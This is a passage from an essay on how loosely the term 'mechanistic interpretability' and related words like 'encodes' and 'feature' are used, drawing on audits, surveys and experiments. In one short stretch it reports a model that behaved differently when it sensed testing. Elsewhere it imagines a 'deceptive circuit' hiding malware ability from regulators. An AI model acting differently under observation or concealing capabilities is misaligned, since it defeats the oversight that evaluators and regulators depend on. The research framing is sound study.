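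Another difficulty is that two incompatible explanations may both appear to satisfy the definition. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid mechanistic explanations of the same model, yet proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that researchers also need standards for choosing between explanations, such as simplicity and the ability to predict new observations. In their terminology, a "valid" mechanistic explanation meets the definition but may still be wrong. A grant officer or journalist who didn't know this could easily take the phrase as an endorsement, so a stricter definition could create a new misunderstanding.

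### Would better definitions have helped the developer?

In this example, changing the verb "encodes" would help more than redefining "mechanistic interpretability". If every researcher adopted the four-condition definition, the team with the refusal probe would have to stop calling its work mechanistic interpretability, but the developer would still read that the layer "encodes refusal" and could still expect steering to work. If the team kept the label but wrote that refusal was decodable from the layer and that it had not tried changing the activations, she would have much less reason to make that mistake.

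Verbs like "encodes" are working terms, just as "feature" and "circuit" are, and defining mechanistic interpretability does not fix their meaning. Even Joshi and colleagues use "encodes" inconsistently. In their table of causal questions, "encoding" means an association between a given input and the representations that tend to occur with it. When they discuss probes, they say that a concept is encoded only if the model uses it, which takes an intervention to establish. In their guide to classifying other people's claims, they treat "encodes" as a sign of a counterfactual claim. If specialists writing about precise language use the word for all three kinds of claim, an ordinary reader cannot infer the strength of a result from it.

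Some of the mistakes in the refusal example come from overclaiming instead. If the team tested only old jailbreaks, it doesn't have enough evidence to say "This intervention will stop new jailbreaks," whatever definition it uses. Stating the estimand might force the team to notice what it had measured, but a team that wanted to exaggerate could still do so.

A strongly worded claim can still be well supported. Joshi and colleagues describe an unnamed paper that claims to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm a model learned. They judge the wording stronger than the paper's methods alone support, but several groups have replicated the findings, and the mathematical setting leaves less room for rival explanations. A reader who took the claim literally would probably not be badly misled.

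The label could still make matters worse by changing how people read the ambiguous words. A developer who sees "mechanistic" in the title has some reason to assume that "encodes" describes a cause. The title "A probe for refusal" might have made her more careful. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of 186 claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method justified, but they examined only the wording of papers and didn't test whether the label affects what readers believe. A direct test would give developers the same abstract with and without the word "mechanistic" and ask what they would expect to happen if someone changed the activations.

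## The argument that several meanings are harmless or useful

Researchers who see no need for a stricter definition of "mechanistic interpretability" can argue that loose use of the term is harmless, because specialists judge a paper by the work it reports and pay little attention to the label. They can also argue that loose use is helpful, because it lets groups with different aims share tools, workshops and recruits. Either defence could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

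### Reading past the label

A researcher who knows how probes work can judge how far to trust a paper without relying on the word "mechanistic". She can check in the methods section whether the experiments involved changing activations or only training a classifier, which corrects any false impression the label gave her.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a case in which specialists looked past a bold title. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell's "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" presented evidence that a classifier could tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, found that such classifiers generalised poorly. They also argued that a state inside a model counts as a belief only if it drives the model's behaviour appropriately. Marks and Tegmark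 then assembled new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and intervened on the activations to check that they affected the output.

The episode suggests that specialists don't take titles on trust. But reading a methods section could only have shown Levinstein and Herrmann that the paper used a probe, not that the probe would fail on new data.

Immunology, an older science, offers a parallel. According to *Immunology and Population Health* (Fagan, 2023), immunologists have their own concepts and terminology, yet they regularly and effectively work with clinicians and population health experts. They do this without broad agreement on theories, methods or concepts, partly because their subject has many sides. So disagreement over concepts need not stop useful work, though the example doesn't show that disagreement helps.

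The ambiguity of "feature" can confuse even specialists because its meanings are closely related. Williams and colleagues point out that the word can refer to something in the model or to something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. "Both models share this feature" could mean that both models represent the bridge, or that both represent it in the same way. If a methods section uses "feature" for both vehicle and content, readers can't tell which is meant.

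Barez and colleagues had to deal with words that have several meanings when they compared methods across the field. They restate what each method assumes about the model and how strong a claim it supports, to separate disagreements about evidence from disagreements about terms. Specialists can evidently work out what is meant, but consistent terms would have spared them this extra work.

### When loose terms bring people together

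Star and Griesemer (1989) make a classic argument that people can cooperate without agreeing on meanings. Their paper, *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Joseph Grinnell, its director, wanted evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive natural selection. Alexander wanted to record California's wildlife before it disappeared. The university wanted funding and prestige, and many of the trappers who supplied skins wanted to be paid. Star and Griesemer conclude that "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work."

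They use the term "boundary objects" for the things these groups shared, such as animal species and the terrain of California. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough to keep a common identity across groups. By this account, "mechanistic interpretability" could also be a boundary object. Researchers would use the term loosely when talking with other teams and give it a precise meaning within their own.

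But Star and Griesemer also say that the museum could not have managed its diversity through "a simple pluralism or a laissez-faire solution". It needed standard methods too. The museum let people disagree about purposes but was strict about the information they handed over. Grinnell wrote exacting rules for collecting, labelling and storing animals, and he held that any specimen or record out of order was lost. Trappers could think what they liked about evolution, but the museum wanted intact skulls, and Alexander complained that it was next to impossible to stop trappers from hitting animals on the head.

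In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star complained that much of the work using her concept of boundary objects had concentrated on their flexibility. It had paid less attention to the arrangements for sharing work and information, and to how people move between loose common uses and precise local ones. Her original case was also a single museum, and she and Griesemer admitted that they had told the director's and the patron's side more fully than the collectors'.

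Mechanistic interpretability has a flexible label but not much of a standard method. Barez and colleagues count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems and say that researchers often validate their methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible.

The term "lineage" in biology is a closer comparison, because it names a shared concept. Biologists define a lineage broadly, as a genealogical sequence of biological entities. These entities can be species or cells, so researchers who trace the descent of cells could adapt principles and methods from the study of the descent of species. In the thesis *Biological Lineages in Philosophical Focus*, Neto grants that such imprecision may harm communication and reasoning, but argues that it also helps biologists integrate their work.

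"Lineage" is useful in this way because it has one broad meaning, whereas "mechanistic interpretability" has several, and a reader can have the wrong one in mind. The example of "lineage" therefore supports adopting a single broad definition, such as the one Google DeepMind's team published in December 2025, much more than it supports keeping several definitions.

A loose term can also mark a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Biologists use "evolutionary novelty" for a qualitatively new trait, such as the first fins of fish. Brigandt argues in *How are biology concepts used and transformed* that the concept sets a research agenda. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that resolving what "neural representation" means in neuroscience takes empirical research as well as philosophical analysis.

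The same may be true of "feature". A definition that tied the word to single neurons would have needed revision once researchers found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. This is a good reason to keep working terms provisional, but a much weaker reason to leave the field label loose, because nobody needs an experiment to decide whether "mechanistic interpretability" includes probes.

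The label "mechanistic interpretability" attracted students and money, and members of both research communities now use it. But a label can be popular without being ambiguous. Researchers could have gathered under "research on model internals", with one broad meaning, if that phrase had been equally exciting. It might not have been, since Olah chose "mechanistic interpretability" to signal seriousness, and part of its appeal may have been the promise of reverse engineering. If recruits and funders came for the narrow sense but ended up supporting work in the broad sense, the ambiguity helped the field grow by misleading them. This is a guess about their motives, which a survey of recruits could check.

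### One name for several measures

Loose vocabulary encourages two mistakes that psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The first is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, and the second is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ. Both make results hard to combine. If one study finds that a treatment reduces "anxiety" and another finds no effect, a reviewer can't tell whether the studies conflict until she knows whether their questionnaires measure the same thing. If a third study calls the same thing "distress", she may never find it. Casper's complaint about "superposition" and "disentanglement" resembles this last problem, although those two terms name closely related ideas, not the same idea.

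Clearer terms would not have prevented all of psychology's problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up, to questionable research practices that produced widespread false positives. Psychologists responded with measures such as using larger samples and publicly registering their analyses in advance, which do not make terms clearer.

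Research on introspection in language models faced a problem much like the jingle fallacy. Williams and colleagues recount that early studies, from 2022, measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. A model can produce accurate reports by inference, because its training data contain plenty of information about similar systems. Binder and colleagues therefore used a stricter test in 2025, checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Lindsey, at Anthropic, drew on much of this work in experiments that injected states into a model's activations. Lederman and Mahowald then argued that his results show a model can detect that something inside it has changed, but don't show that it has direct access to what the change was.

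Reporting one's own states accurately, having privileged access to them and noticing a disturbance are different abilities. Readers would learn very little from a review that pooled these results as evidence of "introspection". Williams and colleagues present the case as a success for collaboration with philosophers, which they have an interest in promoting, but researchers also made progress here by splitting a loose term into more exact ones.

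Biology also offers evidence that multiple meanings can cause harm. According to *Reconsidering the Meaning of Concepts in Biology* (2018), even a single textbook may use "gene" or "adaptation" in different senses without explanation, which can mislead students and hide real differences between concepts.

### Many explanations of one network

Williams and colleagues also defend explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes call for different, equally legitimate kinds of explanation. Their model is the life sciences, where some researchers study ecosystems and others study organs or molecules. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and the word "mechanistic" applies equally well to both.

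They think interpretability researchers too often assume that a network has one true set of parts. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, speak of "carving neural networks at their joints". Depending on choices such as the size of a sparse autoencoder, researchers may find one feature or several narrower ones in its place. The assumption leads many to treat this variation as a sign that they have not yet found the real features.

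A pluralist chooses features according to their use. Suppose a small autoencoder has one feature for legal text, and a larger autoencoder has separate features for contracts and court rulings. The single feature may be enough for a filter that blocks legal advice, but someone tracing a mistake about contracts will probably want the narrower ones.

Pluralism also gives behavioural tests a bigger role. Williams and colleagues reject a sharp contrast between studying a network's behaviour and studying its mechanisms, because the way a model fails on unusual cases can show which algorithm it is probably using. They say the level that matters most depends largely on the researchers' goals, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

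Accepting several explanations as legitimate for different purposes doesn't justify vague terms, because a pluralist still has to state her purpose and level of detail. If she reports that a model "has a feature for legal text" without saying how she found the feature, readers can't tell whether her account is consistent with a more detailed one or contradicts it.

Pluralism justifies accepting several explanations only when they can all be true. An account of a neuron firing and an account of its ion channels can both be right, but two accounts of a circuit cannot if they predict different outputs from the same intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which many incompatible circuits passed tests for both accuracy and simplicity, so this problem can arise in practice. When the wording is vague, readers can easily mistake such a contradiction for a difference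 in perspective.

Williams and colleagues are pluralists, but they also keep to the narrow sense of mechanistic interpretability. They say that a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon, so they accept explanations at many levels, but only causal ones. They are less strict about whose work counts, and apply the label to older work in NLP and computer vision as well as to the community that grew out of Olah's Circuits articles.

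### Stating the aim and testing the claim

Barez and colleagues show how a field can pursue several aims without confusing them. They sort current interpretability research into six orientations, each with its own goal and standard of success.

| Orientation | Goal | Standard of success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without waiting for full understanding | Performance on proxy tasks | May leave the mechanism unexplained |
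| Ambitious | Understand the model's computation completely | Faithful explanations that let people predict what the model does | High cost, with current tools far short of the goal |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms and abilities form during training | Measurable transitions that match the formation of a mechanism | Access to training records |
| Across time | Predict and shape future behaviour through training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Access to training records |
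| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its actual mechanisms | Plausible but false reports |
| Automated | Analyse large models with AI assistance | Coverage, scale, robustness and faithfulness | Errors repeated across everything the system analyses |

The scheme helps when people disagree about whether a result is good. Researchers studying Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, found that it behaved differently when it saw signs that someone was testing it. They used steering to suppress this awareness and see how the model behaved without it. The result is a success by the pragmatic standard but leaves most of the work undone by the ambitious one, because nobody has explained how the awareness arises. Two researchers can agree on both points if each knows which standard the other has in mind, but they may argue at length if they say only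 "mechanistic interpretability".

The six research orientations in the survey by Barez and colleagues don't settle what "mechanistic interpretability" covers. They define the term by two criteria: the work must engage with a model's internals, and it must establish causal claims by intervention. Yet they also write that pragmatic researchers may use methods that ignore internals, and that introspective research can involve asking a model a follow-up question in a chat window. Some of this work would fail their definition. They present the six as orientations in AI interpretability generally, which makes the inconsistency less serious, but a reader who knows only the survey's title would expect all six to be mechanistic.

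Stating an aim doesn't show that researchers have achieved it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore lets researchers choose their aims but sets strict rules for each claim. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about five in every hundred tests on pure noise will look significant.

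The paper reports a similar result in a language model, a copy of BERT with random weights that had learned nothing. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could still predict this to some extent. Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations, but some false findings are harder to catch because they score well above chance and look weak only when compared with results from a randomised network.

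The paper proposes that researchers specify three things: a set of questions (with a distribution μ that says how often each comes up), a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error *D*. For an explanation *e*, the average error is

*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(*a*(*q*), *s*(*q*))]

Here *q* is a question drawn from μ, *a*(*q*) is the answer researchers find by testing the network, and *s*(*q*) is the answer that *e* predicts. For example, the question might be whether a model will still refuse a certain prompt after researchers disable a certain attention head. If the measure is the share of wrong predictions and the explanation is wrong on 12 of 100 such questions, its estimated error is 0.12.

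According to the paper, a network has no single correct explanation, so researchers may choose the questions and the kind of explanation that suit their purposes. But once they have chosen, it is an objective matter which explanation has the lowest error. They should report that error and its uncertainty, compare the result with what the same method finds in a suitable control, such as a randomised network, and say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

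If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. Ties are a risk because a network may contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Harder tests, usually more targeted interventions, may distinguish between the explanations.

These checks can take little computation. With *B* randomised comparisons, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 comparisons are enough to get below the usual 0.05 threshold. A team could still choose questions that favour its preferred explanation, but the rules make that choice visible. For specialists, the rules would do roughly what Grinnell's did for the museum, and the loose field label would matter much less.

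The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, from its rules. It also exempts studies of what people understand from an explanation, so a claim could satisfy every rule and still mislead readers.

### Readers outside the field

The claim that loose usage is harmless is weakest for people who never see a paper's methods section or couldn't judge it. Conservation science has long had this problem with "biodiversity". As Pence notes in *Putting Ambiguity to Work* (2024), scientists define the word in several incompatible ways, and governments, campaigners and the public give it further meanings. An ecologist can look up which definition a colleague used, but a minister who promises to protect biodiversity may not know that the word has more than one.

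A technical term's everyday meaning can also mislead people. Someone who hears that healthy living "strengthens" the immune system might infer that a vaccine is an artificial substitute for natural strength. That inference is reasonable given what she has heard, and immunologists' ability to work together despite their own disagreements does not correct it.

The term "deception" could cause similar trouble in AI. On a standard philosophical view, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause her to believe something false, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that a researcher might call deceptive. One hides from regulators the model's ability to write malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and tells her to seek emergency care.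 All three conceal information that the model contains, so an ordinary interpretability method might flag them all.

Suppose a company tells a regulator that it can find and remove "deceptive circuits". A specialist would ask which kind it had tested. An official with only the company's summary might not know to ask, and might approve the removal of a safeguard or assume that a method that found the address circuit would also find the malware one. She would need the company to state in the summary what the method detects and what it was tested on, which a definition of "mechanistic interpretability" would not tell her.

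## What audits of papers and surveys of researchers show

The harm that loose language could do depends partly on how common it is. Several groups have tried to measure this by classifying the wording of papers or asking researchers what they mean by their terms. Most of their figures concern causal claims or the wider field of explainable AI, and very few concern the phrase "mechanistic interpretability".

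### Ten papers and their unstated assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers that use causal terms such as "circuit" and "mediator". They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out one causal explanation.

If researchers patch a few attention heads and the model's answer changes, they may conclude that these heads normally carry out the task. That conclusion assumes that patching did not activate a parallel pathway that is usually inactive. Papers typically report how much the answer changed, but this score can't test the assumption, because such a pathway could have produced the same change. Lin and Liu call it "validation metric substitution" when a paper offers such a score as causal support without stating the assumptions.

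They chose the ten papers to cover circuits and patching, sparse autoencoders, probing, and causal abstraction, which tests whether a network's computation matches a simpler causal model. A single coder summarised each abstract, searched the main text and answered four questions:

1. Does the abstract make a causal claim, and on what basis? Eight abstracts made one only implicitly. Two made one explicitly but did not name a strategy for identifying the cause.
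2. Does the main text state the identification assumptions? No paper had a section for them. Six discussed them in part and four not at all.
3. Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? None did, though three included a partial check of how sensitive their conclusions were.
4. Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? It did in five papers and partly did in three. The two papers that kept them apart were both written to show how such scores can fail.

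The missing section is less serious than it sounds, because a researcher can warn readers just as well under "Limitations". Lin and Liu borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers customarily state how they identify a causal effect, but machine learning has no such custom. The fourth result matters more, because a reader of those papers might take a high score as proof of a cause. Lin and Liu say that they picked the papers to support their position and that the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

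Some of Lin and Liu's remarks about individual papers need caution. They criticise a 2023 paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues, which describes a circuit in the language model GPT-2, for not addressing a concern about parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues could have anticipated this concern, but the paper that Lin and Liu cite for it came out in 2024. Lin and Liu write in their introduction that Wang and colleagues did not state their assumptions, but in their results they credit the paper with a partial discussion. They also say that the team patched 10 attention heads, whereas *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a website on judging such claims, uses the example of a 26-head circuit for the same task. The two numbers may count different things. Lin and Liu have released their evidence for each paper, so readers can challenge their verdicts.

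### Thirty abstracts and two coders

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently, which let them measure how far the coders agreed. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The correction for chance can be large. Two coders who each say "yes" to 90% of papers at random will agree on about 82% of all papers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), but their kappa will be around 0.

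| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Could a test show the claim to be false? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score stand in for assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

On disclosure, chance would have produced about 42% agreement, judging by the figures, so the coders got only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement. They disagreed over whether an informal mention of limitations counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions in an easily recognisable form. But an unclear coding rule would produce the same disagreement. When another person recoded the 30 papers, the kappa between the new answers and the settled ones was just 0.08 on this question.

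The number of papers that used a score in place of assumptions also depended on how disagreements between coders were settled. It was 19 of 30 if the more lenient coder prevailed and 26 if the stricter one did. By the lenient count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders used a score this way, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that well-known critiques of patching have made its users more careful.

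The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Lin and Liu nevertheless treat the absence of a dedicated assumptions section in all 30 papers as their most robust finding. Abstracts rarely list a paper's sections, so the coders would probably have found no such section even if all 30 papers had one. The extension therefore shows what someone learns from the abstract alone, and only the ten-paper audit provides evidence about the full texts.

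### The rule Lin and Liu propose

Lin and Liu want conferences to add a disclosure rule to their submission checklists. Authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or reporting an association. For a causal claim, they would also:

- name in the abstract the strategy that identifies the cause;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
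- test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it;
- discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

For the GPT-2 circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the chosen score measures the behaviour being studied.

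One objection to the requirement is that authors would paste in standard wording. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should be told to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, which is a lot to ask of busy reviewers. Another objection is that much of this work is engineering and doesn't aim at causal science. Lin and Liu answer that such papers can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language.

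The statement in the abstract is probably the most valuable part of the rule, because it takes little effort and reaches people who read only the abstract. It also would not change the field's label.

### Strong words for weaker evidence

Joshi and colleagues published a pilot study alongside their argument for causal language, comparing the wording of claims with the evidence for them. For each claim, a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the strongest causal conclusion the method could support and the strongest one the wording suggested. The wording suggested a stronger conclusion than the method could support in 99 of 185 claims (53.5%). In 23 of these, the method showed only a correlation, while the wording suggested a full mechanism.

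The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), so limited space alone doesn't explain it. This suggests that reading past the abstract does not always correct a strong impression it gives, although a methods section could.

The percentage depends heavily on how the raters were told to interpret certain words. Their instructions put "encodes", "represents" and "performs" in the strongest category, and "may encode" got the same rating as "encodes". A specialist who takes "encodes" to mean "can be decoded from" would not be misled, but the claim would still count toward the percentage. The rate also fell to 41.9% when the same model rated the claims again through an automated pipeline with a fixed prompt. Seven language models given the same instructions agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was, and their agreement was below the threshold set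 in advance by Joshi and colleagues. They warn against citing the result as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

Papers about practical applications had the smallest mismatch. On average, 35% of the claims in the seven applied papers were worded too strongly, compared with 64% in the 16 papers on finding circuits. Joshi and colleagues single out a paper on probes that monitor a deployed system as an example of careful wording, because its claims are about whether the probes worked, not what the model "represents". Seven papers are too few to be sure of this pattern, but if it holds, the papers closest to decisions about real systems are also the least likely to mislead readers about causes.

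### Definitions in explainability research

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider field of explainable AI, using the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2023 and 2025. About 77% of the papers claimed a new method as their main contribution, while only 11% claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability.

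A paper that explained in plain English what it meant by "mechanistic interpretability" would still have counted as a "no", because the question required mathematics and did not mention that term. The 89% figure therefore does not show how many papers left their terms undefined. The check on the model's accuracy was small. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, little more than one check for each of the 20 questions, and agreed with the model on 88% of them.

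They also surveyed people who had used explanation methods. They excluded nine of the 43 respondents because those nine had worked only with models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Of the remaining 34, who were mostly academics, only four had used mechanistic interpretability. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight said they did not know which method to choose.

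Moshkovitz and colleagues blame much of this difficulty on a lack of clear definitions, but they did not ask about definitions. They infer the problem from the 40 methods that the 34 respondents named. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that people may use different methods because they have different tasks. People can also know what "explanation" means without knowing how to check one. For example, a hospital might define exactly what it wants to know about a diagnostic model and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

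Sixteen of the 34 had chosen a method partly because it was popular, while ten cited rigorous research behind it. A fashionable label could therefore influence which methods researchers choose, but four users of mechanistic interpretability are far too few to show whether it does. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to help users and other stakeholders, and largely exempt work on model internals that seeks scientific understanding.

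### What fifteen interviewees meant

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked each interviewee to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and say how the two differ. They contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 between December 2023 and September 2024. Their list of participants shows ten from industry and five from universities, though elsewhere they give the split as nine and six.

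Seven of the 15 said "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Yet ten described explainability as explaining a model's output regardless of what happens inside it, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. Seven and ten make 17, so at least two people must have called the words interchangeable and also given interpretability this more specific meaning. People can evidently use two words loosely in conversation and still distinguish them when asked.

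Researchers varied more in their terminology than practitioners did, so contact with the research literature doesn't seem to have produced agreement. A majority of the interviewees wanted common definitions, though Dhaini and colleagues don't say how many. These interviewees thought shared definitions would help newcomers and make explanation methods easier to adopt. A data scientist at a delivery company thought definitions were especially useful for products that affect people's lives. Industry interviewees named ambiguous terminology among the obstacles to using these methods, along with computing costs and unclear regulations.

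This is the most direct evidence that people who work with explanations find the vocabulary a problem. But it concerns two other words, and the paper gives no example of a project that went wrong because colleagues understood those words differently. The interviewees mostly used methods that estimate how much each word in a text contributed to a model's decision, which is very different from studying circuits. Those who replied to the invitation may also have cared more about terminology than most.

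### Counting uses of the phrase

A brief search found no study that counts how many papers use "mechanistic interpretability" in the narrow or the broad sense, or how many define it. The available counts measure the topic's growth. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on it across three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as in 2024. In the review by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the topic's share of explainability papers rose from 8% to 17% at ICML between 2023 and 2024, and from 20% to 30% at ICLR between 2024 and 2025.

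These counts are also ambiguous, because Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their language model whether each paper claimed to be "primarily about mechanistic interpretability" without specifying in the question what the term covers. They put papers on sparse autoencoders in another category, which could overlap with this one, and suspected that many of those papers were also presented as mechanistic.

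Recent reviews differ on which methods count as mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include probing. Barez and colleagues say that an ordinary probe is not mechanistic by itself but can become so when researchers use the direction it finds to intervene on the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) includes steering vectors, whereas the definition Google DeepMind's team published in 2025 excludes steering done purely for control. These differences are good evidence that specialists use the term inconsistently, but they don't show that specialists confuse each other, since these authors say what they include.

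A proper count would require a random sample of papers that use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Human coders would record any definition each paper gives, check the full text to see whether the researchers intervened on the model, and publish how often the coders agreed. The results would show how often the phrase doesn't match the work it describes.

### Why frequency does not establish harm

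Together, the audits make it likely that papers on network internals often use stronger causal language than their evidence supports, though the exact rate is uncertain. They don't show what anyone believed or did after reading those papers.

Lin and Liu come closest to describing a consequence. They recount how researchers made claims about circuits and sparse autoencoders without stating the assumptions, and how later studies found cases in which such assumptions failed. They think disclosure would have let other researchers examine the assumptions sooner. That is plausible, but the later researchers found the problems without a disclosure section, and for the GPT-2 circuit this took about a year. To show that the omission did harm, Lin and Liu would need an example of work that relied on a faulty claim in the meantime and that researchers would have done differently had they known the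 assumption, but they give none.

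## What experiments show about methods and about readers

Experiments can show more than audits of wording can. Some test the field's methods on networks where researchers can check the answers. Others, from psychology, change the wording of an explanation and measure whether people judge it differently.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Someone who reads that researchers have found the mechanism behind a behaviour will probably assume there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list possible explanations and check each one.

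The first example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or it could look separately for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" and accept either. Méloux and colleagues require a mechanistic explanation to specify which algorithm the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

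Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies for explaining how a neural network computes its outputs. The first is to look for a circuit and then interpret it. To test this, they ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always computed XOR correctly. For each of these, they then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of its neurons, working forward from the inputs. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, and 45,543 in all.

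Researchers who use the second strategy start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. They test each match with a form of activation patching. Suppose one step of the algorithm checks whether both inputs are 1. The researchers replace that step's result with the one it would have had on a different input, copy the matched neurons' activations on that other input into the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network still produce the same output. The share of swaps after which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 matches that scored 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

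The number of distinct explanations is probably lower than these totals. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm but place it in different neurons. Their circuit search also doesn't exclude a circuit that only adds a spare connection to another circuit. But double counting can't explain why two different algorithms both passed a causal test perfectly.

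When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model that uses its neurons for many tasks might therefore have fewer competing explanations, but nobody can list every circuit in a large model to check. Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s and still found 3,209 circuits that worked.

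Stricter tests would probably eliminate some candidates. The full network may not rely on a circuit that works by itself, and disabling that circuit inside the full network could reveal this. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify leaving parts of the network out of their explanation. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough.

A developer who only wants to predict the XOR network's answers can use any of the explanations. If she wants to change one step of the computation, she needs to know where it happens, and the explanations give different locations. A stricter definition of "mechanistic interpretability" would not help her, because both algorithms already passed a causal test. She would need the researchers to tell her that they had tried two algorithms and that both fitted.

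### Features that depend on the size of the autoencoder

The word "feature" can create a similar false impression. If researchers say they have extracted a model's features, a reader may assume that they found all of them and that each one is a basic unit of the model's computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) found evidence against both assumptions.

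They trained eight sparse autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. To compare two autoencoders, they checked whether each feature in one had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some feature in the other, where 1 means the features point in the same direction.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 (about 43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder reduced its error in reconstructing the activations by almost 10%, so these features contained information it had missed. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of equal size, 94% of the features had a close match. The exact percentages depend on the 0.7 threshold for a close match, which they chose after exploring the data, but features below the threshold tended to improve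 the reconstruction.

Larger autoencoders miss less, but many of their features are combinations of simpler ones. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so it can represent a blue square with one "blue square" feature instead of separate features for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the features of a large one to see whether they would break down. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a feature's pieces could pick the feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the features' directions.

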